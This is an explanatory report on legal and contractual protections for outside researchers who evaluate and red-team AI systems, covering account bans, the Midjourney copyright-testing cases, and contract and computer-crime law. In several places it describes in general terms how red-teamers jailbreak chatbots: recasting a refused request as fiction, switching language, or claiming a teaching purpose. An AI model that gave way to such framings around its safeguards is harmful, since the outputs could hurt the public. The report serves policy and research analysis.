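# Legal safe harbors for good-faith AI evaluation and red-teaming research

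## Outside testing of AI systems and the meaning of a safe harbor

A safe harbor for AI research is a company's promise or a legal rule that protects people from lawsuits or from losing their accounts when they test an AI system in good faith. The issue arises because most people use the best-known AI systems through accounts whose contracts restrict testing.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot treats job applicants differently according to their names with an old method from labour economics. They write two identical résumés, put a name common among Black Americans on one and a name common among white Americans on the other, and compare the responses. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with fourteen large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time and asked for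 a yes or a no, over 24,024 pairs of applicants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured the white-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black-coded names. Results for one generation of models are evidently a poor guide to the next, so somebody has to keep repeating the test. Employers and courts have reason to care about the results. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

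Now suppose the researcher runs the test through an ordinary ChatGPT account. Typing in 48,048 résumés by hand, at one a minute, would take about 800 hours. A script could be far faster, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise prohibit bots and scripts on ordinary accounts. They also prohibit conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms", which could well include publishing a finding of racial bias.

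Both companies also sell access through a programming interface (an API), which lets software send questions automatically. Gao and colleagues used interfaces of this kind, so the method is workable, but using an API does not settle whether the research is allowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A later passage, about training other models, permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. OpenAI defines neither "unsolicited safety testing" nor "model evaluation", and a test for racial bias could plausibly count as both. If the chatbot declines to choose between applicants and the researcher rewords the question until it complies, she has arguably circumvented a safeguard.

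The terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account, and the usage policy lists the uses and outputs that contract forbids. OpenAI's terms require users to follow its usage policies, and Anthropic's terms incorporate its policy, so a user who breaks a usage rule also breaks the contract. The company can then close the account or, in principle, sue.

### Who tests, and what they can reach

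Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI system by people who neither work for its developer nor are chosen by it. The second condition excludes experts whom companies invite to try a model before release. It also separates the résumé researcher from the kind of auditor that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates, who would have deep access to a company's internal records and unreleased systems. Only the company or a law can grant that access. Most outside assessment today relies instead on public information and released products, as the paper acknowledges.

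Outside testing matters because companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI designed, administered and uses to measure its own models.

Red teaming is narrower than evaluation. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group permitted to imitate an attacker. AI researchers use it for any deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws, with or without the developer's consent (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). A tester who tries to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot is red teaming, but the résumé researcher mostly isn't, because she asks an ordinary question many times and counts the answers.

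How much outside testers need the developer's permission depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the company's servers, so the company can log or block any question and shut the account that sent it. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy.

For *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested private copies of ten downloadable models for hiring bias. They asked each model 121,600 questions on a single graphics processor, and the final run took about 24 hours of computing. They also compared each model with its version from before post-training, the stage at which developers shape a raw model's behaviour. The finished versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison on a hosted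 system, because companies seldom offer the raw version.

A downloadable model comes with a licence that can restrict its use. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 licence ended the user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual-property litigation. But permission to run the model comes with the download, and the developer has no account to suspend and cannot see the questions users ask. This is a large part of why so much red teaming in 2024 used Llama models.

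Testing only those systems is not enough, because they are often not the ones the public uses. Researchers would rather examine a system with millions of users, where a flaw does harm now. When a hosted system doesn't answer a question, however, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused it or the website cut the reply short.

The API doesn't fully solve this either. To test whether health chatbots give different advice to different kinds of patient, Gorijavolu and colleagues built simulated users who varied in location, browsing context and beliefs. The consumer product may draw on a user's location, cookies, account history or memory of earlier conversations, but a model queried through the API may not receive any of this. The differences might therefore appear only in the browser version, where terms of service, rate limits and bot detection hindered testing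 at scale. This is one team's account of an unsuccessful evaluation, so it can't show how often others have the same problem. But the obstacles are built into the products and would affect anyone who tried a similar test. Gorijavolu and colleagues compare their position to that of security researchers before safe harbors became normal.

### How software security got its safe harbors

Software security researchers faced this problem before AI researchers did, and in a more severe form. To prove that an outsider can break into a system, a researcher may have to break into it, and anti-hacking laws punish access without permission. Many of these laws are broad enough to cover good-faith testing, and some academics who found flaws were threatened with legal action or sued. Written permission, given in advance, became the common remedy.

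A safe harbor usually takes the form of a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which an organisation states which of its systems outsiders may test, what they must not do, where to report flaws and how long to wait before making a report public. Many organisations also offer a bug bounty, a cash reward for each flaw reported. Longpre said in a talk on the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that Google alone pays more than $12 million a year in bounties.

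HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations, describes a safe harbor as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. Authorisation matters because anti-hacking laws forbid unauthorised access. Good faith has a fairly settled meaning in this field. The researcher enters the system solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to improve safety. A safe harbor does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

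Under a safe harbor, the researcher agrees to test only the listed systems, leave users and their data alone, and delay publication. The organisation gives up its right to sue over the testing it has permitted. In return, it learns about a flaw before a criminal finds it, and it may also gain a useful legal argument. Some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so a tester's access may not count as a data breach that the organisation must report.

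Such a promise gives researchers little protection if the organisation can decide afterwards that they acted in bad faith. HackerOne therefore advises against leaving that judgment to the organisation alone, and against withdrawing protection retroactively. It also wants protection to apply from the start of the research, because a researcher who is protected only after filing a report has done all the risky work without it. Even a well-drafted promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so prosecutors are free to ignore it. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, however, federal prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research.

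The practice is now common. The Justice Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA both recommend it, and the organisations that offer safe harbors include General Motors, the US Postal Service and Britain's Ministry of Defence.

The usual definition of good-faith research refers to security flaws, so it doesn't cover many problems with AI systems. A chatbot's bias towards certain applicants' names, for example, is not a flaw that an intruder could exploit. Longpre and colleagues widen the definition to cover research into any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows, including bias, hate speech and dangerous instructions. Researchers also lacked proper channels for reporting what they found. In an October 2024 talk, Longpre described researchers who found an attack that worked on several companies' models and had to search for individual employees' email addresses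 to report it. HackerOne has since written a separate safe harbor for AI research.

### The social-media precedent

Social media offers a discouraging precedent, in contrast to the encouraging one from security. In September 2020, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory, a website that showed who was paying for political ads on social media and whom the ads targeted. Some of the data came from volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook.

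On 3 August 2021, Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* reported that Facebook had disabled the NYU researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data interfaces. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* reproduces a statement in which Mike Clark, a Facebook director, said the reason was unauthorised data collection. Clark added that Facebook was protecting people's privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The FTC denied that its rules were the reason, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*.

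Facebook's privacy concern may have been sincere, but its response was poorly suited to it. The Markup pointed out that the company closed the researchers' personal accounts but left the browser extension running. The researchers lost access to Facebook's own research tools. Laura Edelson, who helped run the project, lists these in a statement in Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) as the data in the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive of advertisements, and CrowdTangle, a service for tracking how posts spread.

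Facebook could do all of this without going to court, so a promise not to sue would not have helped the researchers. Proposals for AI therefore now ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor commits a company not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows set rules. A technical safe harbor commits it not to suspend or restrict accounts because of such research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had already proposed a legal safe harbor for research on social-media platforms, and the researchers who wrote a 2024 open letter to AI companies drew on that proposal.

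AI companies have more power over outside researchers than Facebook did. People can use a search engine without an account, and posts on many social networks are public, so outsiders can study both without permission. Longpre and colleagues observe that the leading AI systems require accounts and show their outputs only to the person who asked. The NYU volunteers could record advertisements that Facebook was going to show them anyway, but ordinary use of an AI system would not produce a test with 24,024 matched pairs of résumés. A researcher has to submit them herself, from an account that the company can close.

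### Another use of the same words

In law, a safe harbor is any provision that protects someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. In AI policy, the term can refer to two different protections. A research safe harbor protects testers from the company whose system they test. Another kind shields AI developers from liability when their systems cause harm, provided they have taken specified steps, such as submitting to an audit. Someone could sensibly support either and oppose the other, so with any bill that advertises an "AI safe harbor", it helps to check who gets the protection, and against whom.

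Brundage and colleagues treat protection for researchers separately from protection for developers. They favour protecting good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice. They are wary of shielding developers, and find the case for it strongest where a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that the best precautions could not plausibly have stopped. They think giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

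Professional auditors complicate the division a little. An auditor might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examining, for fear of being sued by a company whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors against such lawsuits, but only narrowly, because a careless law could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm the audit was supposed to catch.

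## Terms of service and account bans

An AI company can stop an outside test without suing. It can close the tester's account if it decides the tester broke the contract, even if a court might later disagree.

Suppose a researcher tests whether she can get a chatbot to write recruitment leaflets for a violent extremist group. She asks directly, and it refuses. She then presents the request as a scene from a novel, repeats it in a less common language and tries a few dozen other variations. Much of red teaming consists of wording requests to get around a model's restrictions, which users call jailbreaking.

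### From the clause to the ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", with jailbreaking as an example, unless the user has "prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI tells users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The 2025 version of its business agreement contains the same words, so the rule also applies to researchers who pay for the API. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok, adopted terms for January 2026 that forbid jailbreaking intended to override safety controls.

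Anthropic also invites users to report biased or harmful answers. A user who gets an extremist leaflet by accident can report it without having broken the contract, but a researcher who used a jailbreak to get it cannot. The researcher could ask for authorisation first, but then Anthropic would decide who tests its models, and the test would no longer be a third-party evaluation.

Buying access through a reseller gives researchers little extra protection. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* calls such testing a valuable part of safety research, but requires customers to get approval first because most developers' terms do not support it. Customers who test without approval may lose access to the whole platform.

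Midjourney, which sells an image generator, has the broadest ban clause. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) let it ban a user "at any time, and for any reason". They also forbid automated tools, which rules out most large tests regardless of their purpose.

Enforcement usually begins with software. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and trained staff then assess flagged accounts in context, partly because the software can miss that context. Human review matters a great deal to red-teamers because any filter is likely to flag forty attempts to obtain an extremist leaflet. But the reviewer mostly sees the same attempts, which contain little to show why the researcher made them unless she has explained herself somewhere.

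Anthropic counts an API customer's violations across the entire account and bases its warnings on thresholds in that count, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. If a university laboratory shares one account, one student's red teaming could therefore lead to a warning for a colleague who only summarises papers.

Penalties vary by company. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a reason for a warning, and further violations can lead to permanent account closure. It typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access, suspend them or ban them if it suspects a violation. An earlier version of the policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, used "learn" instead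 of "suspect". The current wording sets a lower bar for action, though it may have changed nothing in practice.

A banned user may lose money. Midjourney gives no refund for the current subscription period, and payments to OpenAI are non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise. For a researcher, losing access to the account is usually worse than losing the fee. Longpre and colleagues point out that people who red-team a model often depend on the same account for their other research. Anthropic lets banned holders of individual accounts log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. Anthropic also forbids users to get around a ban with another account, and Midjourney allows each person only one account.

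Complaints from ordinary customers give some idea of the harm a ban can cause. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing more than two years of conversations and some prepaid credit, and remaining locked out after OpenAI had recognised its error. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* describes an organisation whose administrators could no longer see its bills and could only guess whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. Nobody has verified either story, and neither writer was testing a model. But a laboratory that lost its account would face the same problems and would also be left with an unfinished experiment.

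### The Midjourney case

The best-documented bans of an outside tester arose from research into copyright. In December 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, tried an early release of Midjourney's version 6. His short prompts about well-known films produced images nearly identical to shots from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, joined him for further tests. They published the results in January 2024 as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*.

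If a prompt names a film, the company can easily argue that the user asked for the copy. Marcus and Southen therefore wrote prompts that named neither the film nor the character, and Midjourney still produced a recognisable Darth Vader and other figures from *Star Wars*. They then got whole film frames using only the word "screencap" and routine settings. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games. The results show that a customer could infringe someone's copyright without meaning to. They don't establish how often Midjourney copies, and Marcus and Southen don't claim otherwise.

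Southen says in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* that Midjourney banned him within eight hours of his posting the first results. In The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money*, he says the company also removed him from its Discord chat group and deleted images from his account. He opened new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney closed those too and kept the fees. By March 2024 he reported three bans and nearly $300 in personal costs. Longpre and colleagues also mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, which made accounts harder to replace.

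Just before Christmas 2023, Midjourney changed its terms. The old version had threatened users whose knowing infringement cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The new clause told users not to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and said that those who did could face legal action or a permanent ban. Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, an independent record of the change, confirms that the threat of legal action had previously applied only where Midjourney lost money. The 2026 terms still include the new clause but not the line about coming to find people.

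The word "try" is a problem for testers, because anyone testing whether the system copies films has to try to make it copy one. Southen could answer that he only wanted to see whether Midjourney would violate anybody's rights and wasn't trying to violate them himself, but Midjourney would be the first to judge that answer.

Marcus and Southen believe Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing fits, and according to Longpre and colleagues the suspensions came without warning or justification. Another possible explanation is that Midjourney, which artists had already sued over copyright, wanted to stop anyone who produced copied images in bulk, whatever their purpose. I find it hard to choose between these explanations on timing alone, but under either one, a tester who worked under his own name and published his methods lost his access and the fees he had paid.

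Another Midjourney user, Tim Boucher, came across a gap in the company's filters while making pictures of a "dystopian resort". He told the Daily Dot that he permanently lost his account less than 24 hours after a news site wrote about the gap, though he only presumes that the article caused the ban. According to Boucher, the Daily Dot opened its own account after the ban and found that prompts such as "beach party photos" still did not trigger the filters.

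### The o1 warnings and later cases

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length in text before it answers. OpenAI hid most of that text, and some users tried to get the model to reveal it. They received emails that accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatened to cut off their access to the model, according to Futurism. One of them, Dyusha Gritsevskiy, got the email just for including the words "internal reasoning" in a prompt, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*.

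These were warnings, and the reports rest largely on users' social media posts. Users also can't be certain which words set off a filter. The episode is more useful as evidence of what a company may count as a safeguard. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage, and also for user experience and to keep the option of monitoring the model's thinking. A rule against bypassing safeguards can therefore protect a trade secret as well as the public, and both uses of the rule obstruct researchers who want to check whether a model's visible answer matches its reasoning.

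No researcher's ban from 2025 or 2026 appears to be documented as fully as Southen's. The closest recent dispute was over Anthropic's plan, in June 2026, to covertly limit how much its new model, Claude Fable 5, would help people develop competing AI models. Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible after researchers objected, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A covert limit doesn't remove anyone's account, but it could spoil an evaluation, because the tester would measure a deliberately weakened model and report the result as the model's real ability.

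### Reasons and appeals since the 2024 survey

Longpre and colleagues surveyed the policies of seven companies in early 2024. They checked whether each company explained how it enforced its usage policy, gave users reasons when it acted against them, and offered an appeal. They also listed the companies that, to their knowledge, had suspended the accounts of people doing public interest research.

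| Company | Explained its enforcement | Gave reasons | Offered an appeal | Known to have suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Partly | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

Midjourney had suspended the most accounts. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the cases other than Southen's to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers did or what the companies told them.

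OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved how they handle bans. OpenAI now tells users to look for the reason in the notice they receive, and provides links for appealing warnings, suspensions and closures. Its content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), is a little less firm, stating that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. The survey found no appeals process at Anthropic, which now has a form for banned users, though the page describing it warns of slow replies. Midjourney's 2026 terms, whose section on bans includes the sentence "We are not a democracy," mention arbitration for legal disputes but no appeal against a ban.

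A researcher's contractual protection against an account ban also depends on location. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, allow the company to close an account only if it has determined, "acting reasonably and objectively", that it has grounds. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, with some exceptions. Its terms for US users contain neither commitment.

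Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Reversals rose from about 4% of appeals to about 11%. Most of the growth in bans came after the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts.

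Those totals cover all users, including people who signed up from countries Anthropic does not serve, so they can't be used to determine how many researchers lost access. They do show that many users are wrongly banned and that some appeals succeed.

An appeal may help a red-teamer less than it helps other users. OpenAI asks people who appeal to explain why they think its decision was a mistake. Someone whose innocent question tripped a filter can do that easily. The researcher with the extremist leaflets did try to bypass the safeguards, so there was no mistake under the wording of the rules. She can explain that she was doing research, but she still needs a rule that excuses research, which an appeals form doesn't provide.

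### Why companies enforce the rules

Some of the accounts that companies ban belong to real abusers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a banned ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a large, well-funded covert influence operation. Such people can use the same jailbreaks as researchers and can also claim to be researchers, so a company that accepted that claim from anyone who made it would fail to stop abusers who were willing to lie.

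Good-faith testing and misuse are sometimes hard to tell apart even after the fact. In 2023 Midjourney banned a video editor named Brown for making fake images of well-known politicians, including one supposedly showing Bernie Sanders cheating on his wife. He meant them as a warning about how easily people could get round the safeguards, according to Dataconomy's *Midjourney bans a video editor over deepfake-esque content* (2023). But he also posted them online, where such images can mislead people regardless of why they were made. A researcher who had reported the images privately would have a much better case.

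Judging each case carefully is difficult at scale. Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and few of those cases can have received a long human review. Advocates of a safe harbor accept much of this. Longpre and colleagues write that the main challenge in protecting accounts is telling legitimate researchers from malicious actors. Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but he objected to applying the same terms to a malicious user and a safety researcher.

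A filter has good reason to flag the researcher's account, because telling researchers from malicious users is difficult. That difficulty is a weaker reason to keep the account closed once she has given her name, university and research plan. It explains very little in Southen's case, because he was posting his results publicly under his own name.

### How much research do the rules deter?

Longpre and colleagues describe several forms of chilling effect, in which people avoid doing or publishing research for fear of the consequences. Many researchers waited for someone else to go first, then copied what that person had done without being penalized. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Others might choose milder attacks, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. Asking for permission did not necessarily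 help. The team emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply.

These observations come from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who all worked on evaluation or red teaming. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this skews the sample, since it leaves out people who decided against such research. Omitting those whom the rules had deterred altogether would make the rules' effect look too small. But the participants were also campaigning for a safe harbor and may have remembered their difficulties better than their uneventful projects, which could make the effect look too large.

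The popularity of Meta's downloadable Llama models among red-teamers is also ambiguous evidence. Researchers who used them had no account to lose, but having their own copy also let them inspect the model's internals and kept it from changing during an experiment. They might well have preferred these models even if every company had promised not to ban researchers.

Plenty of research on hosted models has gone ahead despite the providers' rules. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite dozens of red-teaming papers, including several on OpenAI's models, and describe enforcement as "often lax". In *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, Naik (2026) reported 26,500 red-teaming tests of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run between April and May 2026. The tests covered 22 categories of risk and produced 468 findings with a severity of at least 8 out of 10.

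Some researchers have lost accounts, and others have changed their plans for fear of losing theirs, but nobody knows how many. No later survey seems to have measured the effect. Counting published papers would miss abandoned projects. A useful survey would have to include people who could have tested a hosted model but chose not to, and ask them why.

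## Liability under contract and computer-crime law

A company that closes a tester's account can also sue her for breach of contract or under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A breach is fairly easy to prove, but the company would probably win little money. The CFAA claim is weaker against someone who used her own account, but more frightening because violating the CFAA can also be a crime. Longpre and colleagues list the CFAA among the laws that developers could use against researchers.

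### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a company generally has to show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the tester broke a term, and that the breach harmed it.

There is seldom doubt that a contract exists. US courts mostly hold people to online terms if the website gave them reasonable notice, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025). Judges enforce terms that users had to click to accept, but not terms that were only posted somewhere on the site. Enforcement is less certain when a sign-in page mentions the terms near the button. ChatGPT has such a page, and Anthropic requires new users to accept its terms. Someone who never logged in has a better defence. In 2024 a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram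 posts without using an account.

The breach may be just as easy to prove, because a red-teamer who jailbreaks Claude without Anthropic's authorisation has broken a written rule, whatever her reasons.

Harm is much harder to establish. A tester who pays for API access has paid for the computing she used. The company might claim the wages of staff who investigated her, but investigating one account is unlikely to have cost much. Bad publicity could cost far more, but the company would have to show that customers left because she broke a rule rather than because of the flaw she found. Henderson and Lemley say it isn't obvious what remedies AI companies could seek. A court might order the tester to stop, but the company can achieve much the same thing by closing her account.

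Some terms may also be unenforceable. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that would recreate copyright under another name, and these can include contract claims. Preemption matters for AI because developers probably own no copyright in what their models write. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim was essentially a copyright claim. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected X's claims against Bright Data for similar reasons. Many other courts still follow a 1996 decision under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

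The tester's chances therefore depend on where the company sues and which term she broke. Henderson and Lemley think rules against training rival models on a company's outputs are the least likely to survive a preemption defence, because they come closest to controlling copying. Rules against harmful uses are more likely to survive, and a court might well treat a ban on jailbreaking as one of these. If so, the résumé researcher, accused of extracting output with a script, would have a stronger defence than the red-teamer who got a chatbot to write extremist leaflets. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that Midjourney could have enforced its old threat to "collect that money" from users who infringed copyright, because other people owned the rights.

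AI companies have reasons to avoid suing users for breaching their terms. They trained their models on text from the web, possibly against some websites' terms, and are defending lawsuits over it, so a company that sued over its own terms would look inconsistent. It might also lose, which would help establish that such terms are unenforceable.

But even weak terms can deter research. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They add that companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of using one model's outputs to train another. Henderson and Lemley don't name the companies or the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the accusations were fair. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, according to which people tend to feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. *The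 Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that include voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

A company could add other claims, but they look weaker. One is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property. Since 2003, California's courts have generally required harm to the computer itself. X got a trespass claim past an early stage in November 2024 by alleging that bots had caused server failures, but 48,048 résumés would be very unlikely to make ChatGPT's servers fail. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a company could succeed under Section 1201, the copyright provision against breaking digital locks.

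### What the CFAA forbids

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to punish conduct it compared to breaking and entering. The main provision applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

Someone who logs in to a computer with a stolen password acts without authorization. A user who is allowed on the computer exceeds authorized access if she obtains information she is "not entitled" to obtain. Either can be a crime, and the computer's owner can also sue, usually only if it lost at least $5,000.

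The law contains no exception for research. A person who deliberately enters a system without permission is liable even if she meant to help its owner (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, 2024).

For years, liability under the CFAA depended largely on who decides what a user is "entitled" to obtain. If a website's terms decide it, breaking them can be a federal crime. In similar cases about employees before 2021, four federal appeals courts held that employees could violate the CFAA by using their access for purposes their employer had not approved, while others rejected that view.

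### *Sandvig*, *Van Buren* and *hiQ*

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, brought one of the main cases on this point. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They intended to label the profiles as fake and pay any fees, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. Mislove testified that the risk of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him. A senior Justice Department lawyer said he didn't expect a prosecution but would not rule one out.

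Wilson, Mislove and others sued the government in 2016, arguing that the CFAA violated their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. In his view, a person acts without authorization only if she bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass one, because they would create their own usernames and passwords. Bates reasoned that terms of service are a poor warning of criminal liability because they are long, subject to change and seldom read. He also objected that enforcing them through criminal law would let each website's owner define what counts as a crime.

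The résumé researcher's test of a chatbot is very similar, so the ruling helps her. But Bates said that breaking terms of service might still have consequences under civil law. He didn't decide whether a company could withdraw permission by sending a researcher a letter telling her to stop. He also didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research, because his reading of the CFAA made the issue moot. Other courts may disagree with the ruling, which the researchers' lawyers call "just one judge's opinion" on the ACLU of D.C.'s page about *Sandvig v. Barr*.

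A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to look up information in a police database for a man who was paying him. This broke the rules on how officers could use the database, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access because he was allowed into the part he searched.

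The Court asked whether the gates to areas of a computer are "up or down". If a user may enter an area, the gate is up, and she does not violate the CFAA by entering for a forbidden purpose. She exceeds her authorized access only if she obtains information from areas that are off limits to her, such as other files, folders or databases. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a company can no longer base a CFAA claim solely on a user's breach of a public website's terms. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

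*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a data company, hiQ Labs, that used software to collect public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an injunction that prevented LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The court reasoned that anyone could view the profiles without a password, so hiQ had probably not acted without authorization.

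The hiQ ruling helps people who study public web pages more than people who study chatbots, which mostly require an account. The ruling was also preliminary, and it didn't protect hiQ from contract claims. Later in 2022, the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

### What changes after a ban

A tester takes a greater risk under the CFAA if she continues after the company has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing after the owner has explicitly revoked permission can.

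A California judge applied that decision to AI in March 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offered an agent that shopped on Amazon through its customers' own accounts, and kept offering it after Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter. Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and ordered it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling suggests that breaking a website's terms may support a CFAA claim, but the law is unsettled.

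Perplexity was running a commercial service, so the case is only a rough guide to research, but it is relevant to what Reid Southen did after Midjourney banned him. He was entitled to use the account he ran his original prompts from. When he opened new accounts to finish the work, Midjourney could have argued that he no longer had permission to use its service. Nobody sued him, and a court might not treat an automated ban like a lawyer's letter. Still, a researcher who receives either would be taking a real legal risk if she signed up again under another email address.

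### Can a prompt be hacking?

A red-teamer with a valid account is allowed to enter prompts. The dispute would be over whether the answers come from a part of the system that is off limits to her. No court appears to have decided this.

Albert and colleagues describe how a prompt is usually processed. A filter checks the text, and the software adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions to the model. The model then writes an answer, and another filter checks it. A jailbreak gets past some of these defences. If a court treated the prompt box and the model behind it as separate areas, it could find that a red-teamer had used her access to the box to reach a model that was off limits.

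The Supreme Court's wording in *Van Buren* can support either side. Some passages describe a person entering a closed area, and on that reading the red-teamer is probably not liable, because she only submits prompts. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information located in off-limits areas, which might include information she obtained without entering. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

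Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to treat jailbreaking a model as unauthorized access under computer-crime law. They imagine a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool until the user says she is teaching a cybersecurity class. She has asked a question that the model will answer even though its developer didn't want it to, and she has not broken through any code or used a false password.

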